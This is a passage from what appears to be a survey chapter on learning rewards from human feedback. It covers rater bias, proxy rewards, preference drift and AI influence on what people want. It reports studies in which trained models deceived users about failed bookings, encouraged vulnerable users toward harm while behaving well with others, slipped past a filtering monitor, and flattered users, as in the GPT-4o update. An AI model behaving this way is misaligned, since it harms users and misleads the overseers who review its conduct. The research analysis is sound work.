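Developers can also try to correct for impulsive or biased judgements when they fit the reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering $\beta$, the assumed reliability of a choice, wherever cognitive biases are likely. This helps if some of the data are sound. Suppose half the comparisons between the candid and flattering replies come from unbiased raters. If the fit treats all raters as equally reliable, it estimates the candid reply's lead at about 0.15, when the true lead is 0.4. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 for the biased half raises the estimate to 0.39. But if every rater likes flattery, lowering $\beta$ cannot put the candid reply ahead. Halving $\beta$ for everyone would double the flattering reply's lead, because the fit would need a bigger difference in reward to explain the same choices.

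Sometimes raters judge carefully but cannot see what the system did. A user whose assistant says it has booked her flight will probably give it a good rating, and she may not discover that the booking failed until she gets to the airport. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the main reasons feedback can reward bad conduct. It also cites a user study by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. Giving raters access to the system's logs might help, but adding more raters would not, since none of them can see the missing facts.

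The condition of the raters could matter as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that tired or distressed raters may prefer different answers, for instance ones that offer immediate emotional validation. They extend the Bradley-Terry model so that the score of an answer depends on the rater's state $s$:

$$p_s(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two answers, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The reward model learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states in the data. Suppose rested raters choose a validating answer over a more measured one 40% of the time, and strained raters do so 70% of the time. If half the labels come from strained raters, the validating answer wins 55% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, even though rested raters usually prefer the measured one.

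If raters' moods vary independently around their normal judgement, the effects mostly cancel out. A bias remains if many raters are strained much of the time, as might happen when a whole team works long shifts on upsetting material. Checks that compare raters with one another would miss this bias because the raters would agree. Shared conditions also make the labels less informative. With a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair of labels, the average of 10,000 labels is about as precise as the average of 99 independent ones.

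Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is much less about people who rank chatbot answers. Workers may move between the two kinds of task and carry the strain with them. However, rater state is not yet an established cause of any model's behaviour.

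### Means scored as ends

Feedback can mislead even when the rater is rested, well informed and sensible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that took her choice at face value would cook more vegetables, treating them as an end when they are a means to her health.

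Giving a system some credit for useful intermediate steps can be harmful, as Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example. The states can stand for three kinds of day in Alice's life as a runner. An ordinary day has a true reward of 0, a day of painful preparation has a reward of −1, and a race day has a large reward $M$, here 100. On any ordinary day she can apply for a race, with a 1% chance of getting a place. If she gets one, she can prepare the next day and race the day after, and then she returns to ordinary days.

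Alice's best plan is to keep applying and to race whenever possible. A full cycle takes 102 days on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a day. Suppose her assistant uses a proxy reward that is correct except that it gives preparation a score of 5, because preparation leads to races. Under this proxy, racing whenever possible earns 105 in 102 days, or 1.03 a day, while preparing forever earns 5 a day. The assistant therefore keeps Alice in painful preparation and never lets her race, for a true reward of −1 a day, the worst possible average. Any preparation score above about 0.99, which is less than 1% of the reward for a race, would have the same effect.

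Learning the reward from people's choices can produce exactly this mistake. The value of a state is the reward it brings plus the reward that can follow from it, measured against the long-run average. People tend to choose by value, but the standard method assumes that they choose by the rewards in the clips they compare. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps from the same starting state, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. For Alice, with ordinary days set to zero, this gives:

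| Day | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation | −1 | 97.1 |
| Race | 100 | 99.0 |

Preparation looks almost as good as the race because the race follows it immediately. The failure does not require a large prize, because at these odds Marklund and colleagues' condition for the worst outcome holds once $M$ is above about 1.01. Comparing longer stretches of behaviour gives a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the problem.

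Potential-based shaping, an older method for rewarding progress, avoids this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses the method, which adds the discounted value of the next state to the reward and subtracts the value of the current one. This leaves the best policy unchanged. With hardly any discounting, another day of preparation adds almost no reward, because the assistant starts and ends the day in the same state. The danger comes from repeatedly rewarding the assistant for being in a state instead of for making progress.

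Marklund and colleagues prove the worst outcome only for this small example, but they expect similar problems where a highly rewarding state is hard to revisit, and where a valuable but unrewarding one is easy to stay in. They cite a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it received reward for being close to success.

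Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the learned reward gives credit for short periods of resistance, and cured patients stop coming, the AI therapist gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The company would presumably notice and fix this, but Marklund and colleagues worry that the AI would then settle on another intermediate step, and so on after each fix. Their concern seems fair, although they have no experiment to support it.

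### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

In all these cases, developers would like to subtract the bias and recover what people really value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing behaviour is not enough to work out how to do this. They divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her policy is $\pi = p(R)$. They assume the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

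For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Suppose Alice always orders pizza at night. At least four explanations fit:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Pizza | She picks what she wants |
| Soup | Tiredness overrides her judgement |
| Nothing in particular | She orders by reflex |
| To avoid pizza above all | She reliably picks what she wants least |

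All four predict the same orders in every situation, so observing more orders cannot show which is correct. The choice matters a great deal to an assistant that acts on it. The assistant's regret is the difference between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some possible reward function.

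Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that fits must generate Alice's policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The reflex explanation is only slightly longer, because all it adds to the policy is a reward of zero everywhere. The same is true of an explanation in which Alice gains a point for whatever she does, and of one in which she loses a point for whatever she does and chooses as badly as possible. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

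A realistic explanation would need more detail, such as how strongly tiredness affects her and whether it affects her more with pizza than with chocolate. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour does, so an observer must get the rest from another source.

This part of the argument is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support mostly with qualitative reasons. Its weak point is that the shortest program that reproduces Alice's behaviour might calculate what she wants and then apply her biases, which would make the realistic explanation about as short as the absurd ones. Even then, simplicity would not rule out the explanation that Alice wants the opposite of everything we think she wants and pursues it exactly backwards, because adding two minus signs to the realistic explanation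 produces this one.

The most promising reply to the argument starts from the fact that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Nobody would believe, for example, that a friend wants the opposite of everything they seem to want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They hope that a minimal set of these assumptions, with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest.

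In narrow settings, modest assumptions do seem to be enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes research on professional tennis players that set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could then infer what players believed about their own serves. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions a similar study of driving, which assumed that drivers do not want to hit obstacles and used this to estimate their skill. An assumption about how people choose can also help separate means from ends. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a model in which people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of where it ends. Developers can then use the same choices to estimate reward and value separately.

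In some cases, a system can test for a bias by intervening. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly picks among several options and learns from the results. For example, suppose a restaurant serves Alice a good meal half the time. She notices every good meal but remembers 40% of the bad ones as good, so she remembers 70% of her meals there as good. An unbiased diner at a restaurant that serves good meals 70% of the time would behave exactly as Alice does, provided they start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. Someone who sees only their choices can do no better than chance at telling the two diners apart.

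Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of deliberate failures can distinguish a user who discounts bad news about a favourite from one who does not, because only the biased user keeps choosing the option. The test works only if the user starts out confident in the option, and it can fail for a fixed misperception like Alice's. Customers may also object to an assistant that deliberately arranges bad dinners to test them for bias.

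Developers do not always need a unique answer, either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies even though the data only partly determine the reward. This is probably right for most everyday requests, where the plausible explanations lead to similar actions. When people are biased, however, the explanations lead to different actions. The assistant should believe Alice at whichever time she judges better, midnight or breakfast, but it can't learn which that is from her orders.

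### Training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Earlier studies had found sycophancy in language models, but it was unclear how much of it came from training on feedback, since models also learn from text in which people flatter one another. In an early controlled test, Williams and colleagues trained models directly on feedback from simulated users and compared them before and after training.

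The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by another language model, and the simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from replies individually labelled good or bad. The updated model held the next round of conversations, and this continued until the ratings stopped rising.

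There were four environments, with 28 variations and about 128,000 opening situations between them, which the researchers generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Environment | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user describes a temptation, such as drugs or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
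| Action-advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Play down the drawbacks so that the user goes ahead |
| Political-questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the model almost always behaved well, with some exceptions in action-advice. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model praised the plan and told her how to avoid being caught. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful, so the effect wasn't limited to one small model.

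In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad conduct. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore ran therapy-talk again with a mixed population, in which most users rated replies sensibly and as few as 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model's input included notes on each user's background, which hinted at whether the user was independent or easily led. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable 2% and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. Treating all users alike would have earned less reward, because either the majority or the minority would have rated its replies lower.

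The word "gullible" in a user's notes might have made vulnerable users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other clues, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. When the only difference was a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, the model learned to use it. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to tell users apart during the conversation. It still gave harmful responses in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users, but also in 20% of conversations with the others.

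Neither of the two remedies worked reliably. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but even at 75% of the data, they barely reduced the harmful behavior in therapy-talk. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity were also poor at detecting it. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same on them as the original.

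The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but the results varied between environments and no version was clearly best. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking. This was harder for the filter to detect, even though the researchers had given it the tool's errors and instructed it to look for concealment.

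Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, so their figures cannot show how often any of this happens in practice. They wrote the users' instructions, made the booking tool fail every time, and arranged for users who took harmful advice to have a good experience afterwards. They also used another language model to judge most of the conduct. The experiments do show that ordinary optimisation can find and exploit a bias in feedback, even starting from a model with safety training. A few users who rewarded bad advice were enough for this in the simulation, and it is plausible that at least a few real users do the same.

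Wen and colleagues' study partly fills the gap because its evaluators were people, although the stakes were lower. The evidence on longer conversations is weaker. Williams and colleagues tried optimising over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. They expect better methods to make the problem worse, but their experiments don't yet support that. They also didn't measure lasting effects on real users or try to prove when training rewards a system for changing what people want.

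### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, something similar happened in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. According to this account, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

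The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

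A small change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering reply 1.0 higher. If the ratings count for 20% of the total reward, the candid reply still leads by 0.12. At 30%, the flattering reply leads by 0.02, and training will start to favour it. These numbers are illustrative. OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

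Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor safeguard against sycophancy because they measured whether users liked the answers, and users' preference for agreeable answers had contributed to the problem in training.

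OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and then restored the earlier version of the model. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early and comment on them. These measures make OpenAI more likely to notice a biased reward before release, but the thumbs-up data is still biased, so its engineers still have to decide how far to trust users' approval.

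## When people change by themselves: how a learned objective goes out of date

Even unbiased feedback can go out of date, as Alice's January answers about soup and pasta did after she took up running.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent cannot keep up with such changes unless it gets feedback after it acts. In the proof, one of two actions is right each day, and at some point the right action switches. Nothing the agent sees before acting reveals the switch. If the switch is equally likely to come on any of 100 days, an agent without feedback does best by changing actions halfway through, and it is still wrong on 25 days on average. An agent that finds out after each action which one was right makes a single mistake. With feedback, mistakes grow only with the number of switches, rather than in proportion to the number of days.

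The proof assumes that feedback clearly identifies the right action. Real feedback is harder to interpret, because people often give different answers at different times even when what they want hasn't changed.

### Four reasons for a different answer

Suppose Alice chose soup over pasta in January and chooses pasta tonight. The difference may be random. If she prefers soup nine times in ten, she will still pick pasta one night in ten, and any two of her choices will differ 18% of the time. Developers can test this by asking her again over the next few days. If she mostly picks soup, they should leave the objective alone and use the extra answers to make their estimate more precise.

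Alice may also have new information, perhaps that the soup contains twice as much salt as she thought. She still wants to look after her health, and if the assistant offered a low-salt version, she would go back to soup. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence. When one of them told her that the policy no longer applied, she thought less of ChatGPT's answer, but she had wanted an accurate one all along.

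Whether new information should alter the objective depends on what the reward function scores. If it scores dishes, the score for soup has to fall. If it scores salt and flavour, and the assistant separately estimates how much salt each dish contains, only that estimate needs correcting. Keeping the estimate separate from the reward function is better because one correction then fixes the score of every dish made with the same stock.

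Sometimes people form a new preference rather than change an old one. *ACCORD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel assistants, includes "triggered" preferences, which people form only when an assistant shows them something. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates may realise that she wants one when the assistant mentions a shoe that has one, so asking her beforehand would not have helped. Five language models, all released by the end of 2025, shopped for simulated users. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.71 and 0.84 on firm preferences that users already had but had not mentioned, and between 0.09 and 0.30 on triggered ones.

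With real people, it is hard to tell whether a question uncovers a preference or creates one. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe the social media feed they would like. A language model then interviewed some of them, asking what the feed was for and raising cases they had not considered. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their own description, and 23% had no preference. People who revised their descriptions without an interview were split almost evenly between the two feeds. The interview may have helped people put existing wishes into words, which is how Popowski and colleagues mostly explain the result, or it may have led them to form new ones.

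Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boundaries of Automation* that in some tasks the goal becomes definite only as people react to drafts and options. In one of their examples, a person gives quality and cost equal weight, sees that all the available options cost about the same, and then puts more weight on quality. This doesn't clearly show that her preferences changed, because quality would decide between options of equal cost even if her weights had stayed the same. They also mention a clearer case, the compromise effect, in which adding another option can make an intermediate one more attractive.

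Developers should usually add a newly formed preference to the objective, since it doesn't contradict anything the person wanted before. But they should treat it as provisional until she shows the same preference when choosing from a different set of options.

The remaining possibility is that Alice's aims have changed. She now runs long distances and wants meals suited to it. She keeps picking pasta on different days and from different menus, even after learning that the soup is low in salt. This is preference drift, and it makes the old objective obsolete. Developers should normally update the objective, although some changes may deserve less weight than others.

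### The same question, days apart

*Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani and colleagues, measured how often people's answers change. The researchers asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, child dependents, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each person could take part in up to five sessions of 60 choices. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features so that people would not recognise the repeats.

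The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. When a pair was repeated, they departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. The easiest pairs had seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other, while the hardest had four favouring each. People were less consistent on pairs they found difficult and if they took more features into account.

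These figures could arise without any change in people's preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with one fixed reward function would depart from her usual answer 6% of the time if the two patients' scores were 2.75 points apart, and 20% of the time if they were 1.39 points apart. Keswani and colleagues argue that because the instability rises with difficulty, it is more than random noise. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts this rise too, since random reversals are more common when scores are close.

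Comparing whole sessions gives better evidence of change. For each person, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to the 60 choices in each session. They then measured how often the models from two sessions agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement declined as the time between sessions grew, with a statistically significant but weak correlation of −0.12.

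Sixty choices are few for estimating eight weights, so models fitted to two different sessions will differ somewhat even if the person has not changed. This does not explain why agreement declined as the time between sessions grew. Practice or boredom could have caused the decline, though, because sessions that are further apart usually have more sessions between them.

The researchers also sorted people by how steady their repeated answers and their session models were. They found 147 people who were steady on both measures, 153 who were unsteady on both, and 104 in between. Over the sessions, the steady group relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and saving effort, in which case a developer should probably trust their early answers. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better.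 The unsteady group kept using many features but changed the weight they gave each.

These differences affected how well AI models could predict people's choices. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one. For a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points, though this model did worse than the individual networks for every group. Part of the gap would exist without any drift, because inconsistent people are hard to predict even from answers they gave on the same day.

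The researchers trained personal models on one session and tested them on later ones to see whether predictions got worse with time. In three of four tests, the error for the unsteady group rose with the number of questions since training, and the fourth test narrowly missed statistical significance. For these people, a model can start to lose accuracy within days.

The study ran for up to two weeks, but people who completed all five sessions took just over eight days on average, and the first three sessions took about four days. This is long enough to measure how noisy people's answers are, but far too short to observe a change like Alice's recovery or to show how fast moral views change over years. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. The participants were also laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and medical professionals might behave differently.

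A longer record of choices still wouldn't show why someone changed, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. This would probably help, but people don't always describe their own reasoning accurately. The participants with the steadiest answers relied on only a few features but tended to report that more had mattered.

### How much of the past to use

Even if developers know that a preference is drifting, they still have to decide how many old answers to use. Averaging over many answers reduces noise, but the older ones reflect what the person used to prefer.

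Suppose that Alice's liking for pasta is a number that takes a random step every week. The steps are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of $q$. Each week the assistant measures the number with a random error of variance $v$. If it estimates her present liking by averaging the last $n$ measurements, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{v}{n} + \frac{q(n-1)(2n-1)}{6n}$$

The $v/n$ part is measurement noise, which shrinks as the assistant averages more weeks. The rest comes from drift. Alice's latest step is missing from $n-1$ of the measurements, all but this week's. The step before that is missing from $n-2$, and so on. The drift error is therefore $\frac{q}{n^2}\left[(n-1)^2 + (n-2)^2 + \dots + 1^2\right]$, which simplifies to the part of the formula containing $q$.

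With $v = 1$ and $q = 0.03$, the errors are:

| Weeks averaged | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Averaging nearly two years of measurements is no better than using this week's alone. The best window is about $\sqrt{3v/q}$, or ten weeks here. If $q$ were four times as large, the best window would be about five weeks. If Alice were not changing at all, a ten-week window would leave an error of 0.10, while averaging the full hundred weeks would reduce it to 0.01. The best window therefore depends on how fast she is changing, which the assistant has to estimate from the same noisy measurements.

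Gradually reducing the weight of old measurements works slightly better than a sharp cut-off. If each week's measurement gets 0.84 times the weight of the next week's, the error falls to about 0.16, and no other fixed set of weights does better for this kind of drift. But people can also change suddenly. If Alice's liking for pasta jumps after a good race, a ten-week average will reflect only half of the jump five weeks later.

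### Discounting old judgements

Engineers have applied the same idea to language models. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version, NS-DPO (the NS stands for "non-stationary"), gives old comparisons less weight. In terms of the reward, it minimises

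$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, a_i, T) - r(x_i, a'_i, T)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the present, $t_i$ is when a person preferred answer $a_i$ to answer $a'_i$ for prompt $x_i$, and $r(\cdot, T)$ is the reward that fits people's preferences now. The discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and as it approaches 1 the method becomes ordinary DPO.

Pooling equal numbers of Alice's answers from January and June made her look indifferent between soup and pasta. With $\gamma = 0.7$ per month, each January answer counts about 0.17 times as much as a June one. Pasta then wins 78% of the weighted comparisons, so the model ranks it first, with a reward about 1.3 points higher than soup's. Her June answers alone would give a lead of 2.2 points, so the January answers still reduce the estimated lead.

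Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on simulated drift, for example by labelling older data with one reward model and newer data with another that had different priorities. They report that NS-DPO significantly outperformed methods that ignore time and matched ordinary DPO when preferences stayed the same. However, developers train the model on a fixed set of past comparisons and then release it. As Son and colleagues acknowledge, future users will get a model fitted to older preferences, so it will eventually become obsolete too.

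NS-DPO also discounts everything at the same rate. If Alice mentioned in January that she hates mushrooms, this loses weight as fast as her choice of soup, although running has not made her like mushrooms. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, try to forget only what has changed. Their system picks one of several language models' answers for each user and sees only the user's rating of the answer it picked. It chooses the answer with the highest value of

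$$\mu + c\,\varepsilon\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted rating, $\sigma$ is how uncertain the system is about answers of that kind, $\varepsilon$ is its recent average error for this user, and $c$ is a constant. When its predictions for a user are good, the system simply picks the answer with the highest predicted rating. After a run of errors, it tries answers it is less sure about.

In standard methods of this type, $\sigma$ only falls as data accumulate, so the system becomes permanently confident about whatever it has seen often. PEARL raises $\sigma$ again when a prediction is worse than usual for that user, but only for answers with features similar to those of the answer it got wrong. An unusually bad prediction about pasta would make it less confident about pasta but mostly not affect its confidence about mushrooms.

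Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models, after adding simulated changes in preference. With moderate drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than a system that kept learning but always picked the answer with the highest predicted rating. It beat methods that discount or drop all old data by 3 to 10 points. When preferences were stable, PEARL and the simpler system scored about the same. In this simulation, models that stopped learning scored 48.0, which was worse than the 53.7 from picking answers at random.

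PEARL still can't distinguish a real change in preferences from a bad mood. It calculates $\varepsilon$, its running average of error, as 0.3 times the old average plus 0.7 times the latest error, so one error of 0.5 raises an average of 0.1 to 0.38. This lets it react to a real change immediately, but a single careless rating has the same effect. It restored uncertainty after about 40% of interactions, and many of these responses were probably to noise, because random errors would also often exceed their own running average.

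Trying uncertain options is useful because an assistant that serves only soup gets no feedback about pasta. In *PREFER* (2026), a simulated user of a review summariser gradually shifts her interest from one aspect of a product to another. Both learning methods tested adapted to the change after a delay, but the one that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better.

In other cases, the rater's scale drifts while her preferences stay the same. A person who scores a robot's movements may become stricter as it improves, so that a 6 late in training means the same as an earlier 8. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) therefore compares scores only within short windows. It turns ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, into 45 pairwise comparisons and treats small differences as no preference. This assumes only that the rater's standard holds roughly steady for those five seconds.

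### Learning from a few recent examples

Developers can also avoid retraining by including a few of a person's recent choices in a reward model's input, so that it can infer their preferences from them. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied this with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They prove that a simplified transformer given only choices will mispredict some people's preferences, however many examples it gets. The network causes this limit, since under their assumptions enough choices would determine the reward.

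Their solution is to add response times, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, the difference in reward between two options is half the average choice (coded as +1 or −1) divided by the average response time. A simple network can use this ratio more easily than the choices alone.

They tested the idea with GPT-2 on data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. For people unlike those in the training data, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model had 16 examples, but only from 58.1% to 60.5% when it had four. The experiment tested new people and did not follow anyone whose tastes changed. The same model could presumably take Alice's latest 16 choices as its examples, but someone would still have to decide how far back the examples should go. Response times are also hard to collect reliably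 outside a laboratory, and a person may respond slowly just because she is tired.

### Asking again later

These methods try to get more out of the feedback people give at the time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also collect feedback later, after people have had a chance to act on an answer. Their browser extension, BITE, asks users to rate a chatbot's answer right away. If a related email appears later, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, BITE asks them to rate the answer again.

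Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating for 40 conversations, lowering it for 32. Of the five qualities analysed, only trust changed significantly ($p = 0.045$), and this is weak evidence because the study had only eight participants and tested five qualities. Most of the conversations were about homework, and follow-up requests depended on a matching email, so the sample may not be typical.

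BITE only collects ratings and does not update any model. It may be most useful here for explaining why answers change. Participants described trying out advice, checking it against other sources and reconsidering what they had originally asked. In many of these cases their aims had probably stayed the same, so a method that simply discounted the first rating would treat a change caused by better information as preference drift.

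### Where the change comes from

All the tracking methods depend on the assumption that the system did not cause the change in preferences. Son and colleagues attribute drift to "external factors", such as social influence and changes in the environment. In the simulations of drift, the researchers, not the system being tested, changed the preferences. The formula for averaging past measurements rests on the same assumption, since Alice's steps are random and do not depend on what her assistant serves.

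The assumption that people change by themselves is already doubtful for triggered preferences, because the assistant decides which shoes to mention. If the assistant has been soothing Alice's worries about her health, the assumption is false, and tracking her preferences quickly makes matters worse, because a discounting method gives the most weight to her latest answers, which come after the longest exposure to the assistant. At $\gamma = 0.7$ per month, her January request to refuse unhealthy food would count about a sixth as much as her approval of a burger in June.

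## When the system changes what people want

When Alice's assistant learned to soothe her worries about her health, it changed what she wanted, although nobody had told it to and it had no plan to manipulate her. The argument that ordinary training can produce this behaviour has three premises:

1. The system's actions affect what the person will want later.
2. What she wants later affects how much reward the system then receives.
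3. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises total reward.

If changing the person would raise total reward, training can favour doing so, just as it can favour showing her a video she will enjoy.

### Testing the premises

What people see and hear can change what they want. Carroll and colleagues point out that advertising, political campaigns, therapy and education all rely on this. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) cite research by Pennycook and colleagues in which seeing a fake news story made it seem more accurate to people. How much AI systems in use change people is a separate question that only measurement can answer.

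Whether later preferences affect the reward depends on the objective. A recommender that earns a point per click gets each point from the user as she is at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The subscript $\theta_t$ means that step $t$ is scored according to the person's cognitive state at that step. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise this sum. Scoring every step by the preferences measured at the start would stop later preferences from affecting the reward, though this objective has problems of its own.

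The premise about training is the least certain in practice. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three properties of an incentive that people often confuse. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn that behaviour more often than by chance, and *pursued* if the learner does learn it. A recommender might perform better if it made its users more predictable and still never do so, because the benefit takes too long to appear or because better predictions are easier to learn. The argument therefore supports the claim that training can favour changing people, but not that it always will.

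### Influence, and the trouble with doing nothing

To define influence formally, Carroll and colleagues compare a system's policy with an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which does nothing at every step. Let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of cognitive states a person passes through. A policy $\pi$ influences her if

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

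The definition compares probabilities because people also change by chance. Suppose 30 in 100 people like Alice would give up their diet by June without an assistant. If 60 in 100 would give it up with an assistant, the assistant has influenced them. An assistant that reduces the number to 10 has influenced them too, since the definition does not distinguish good changes from bad ones.

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person, so there is no incentive if even one of these policies leaves her development unchanged. The definition concerns the objective and the environment, so it applies whether or not the system represents its effect on her.

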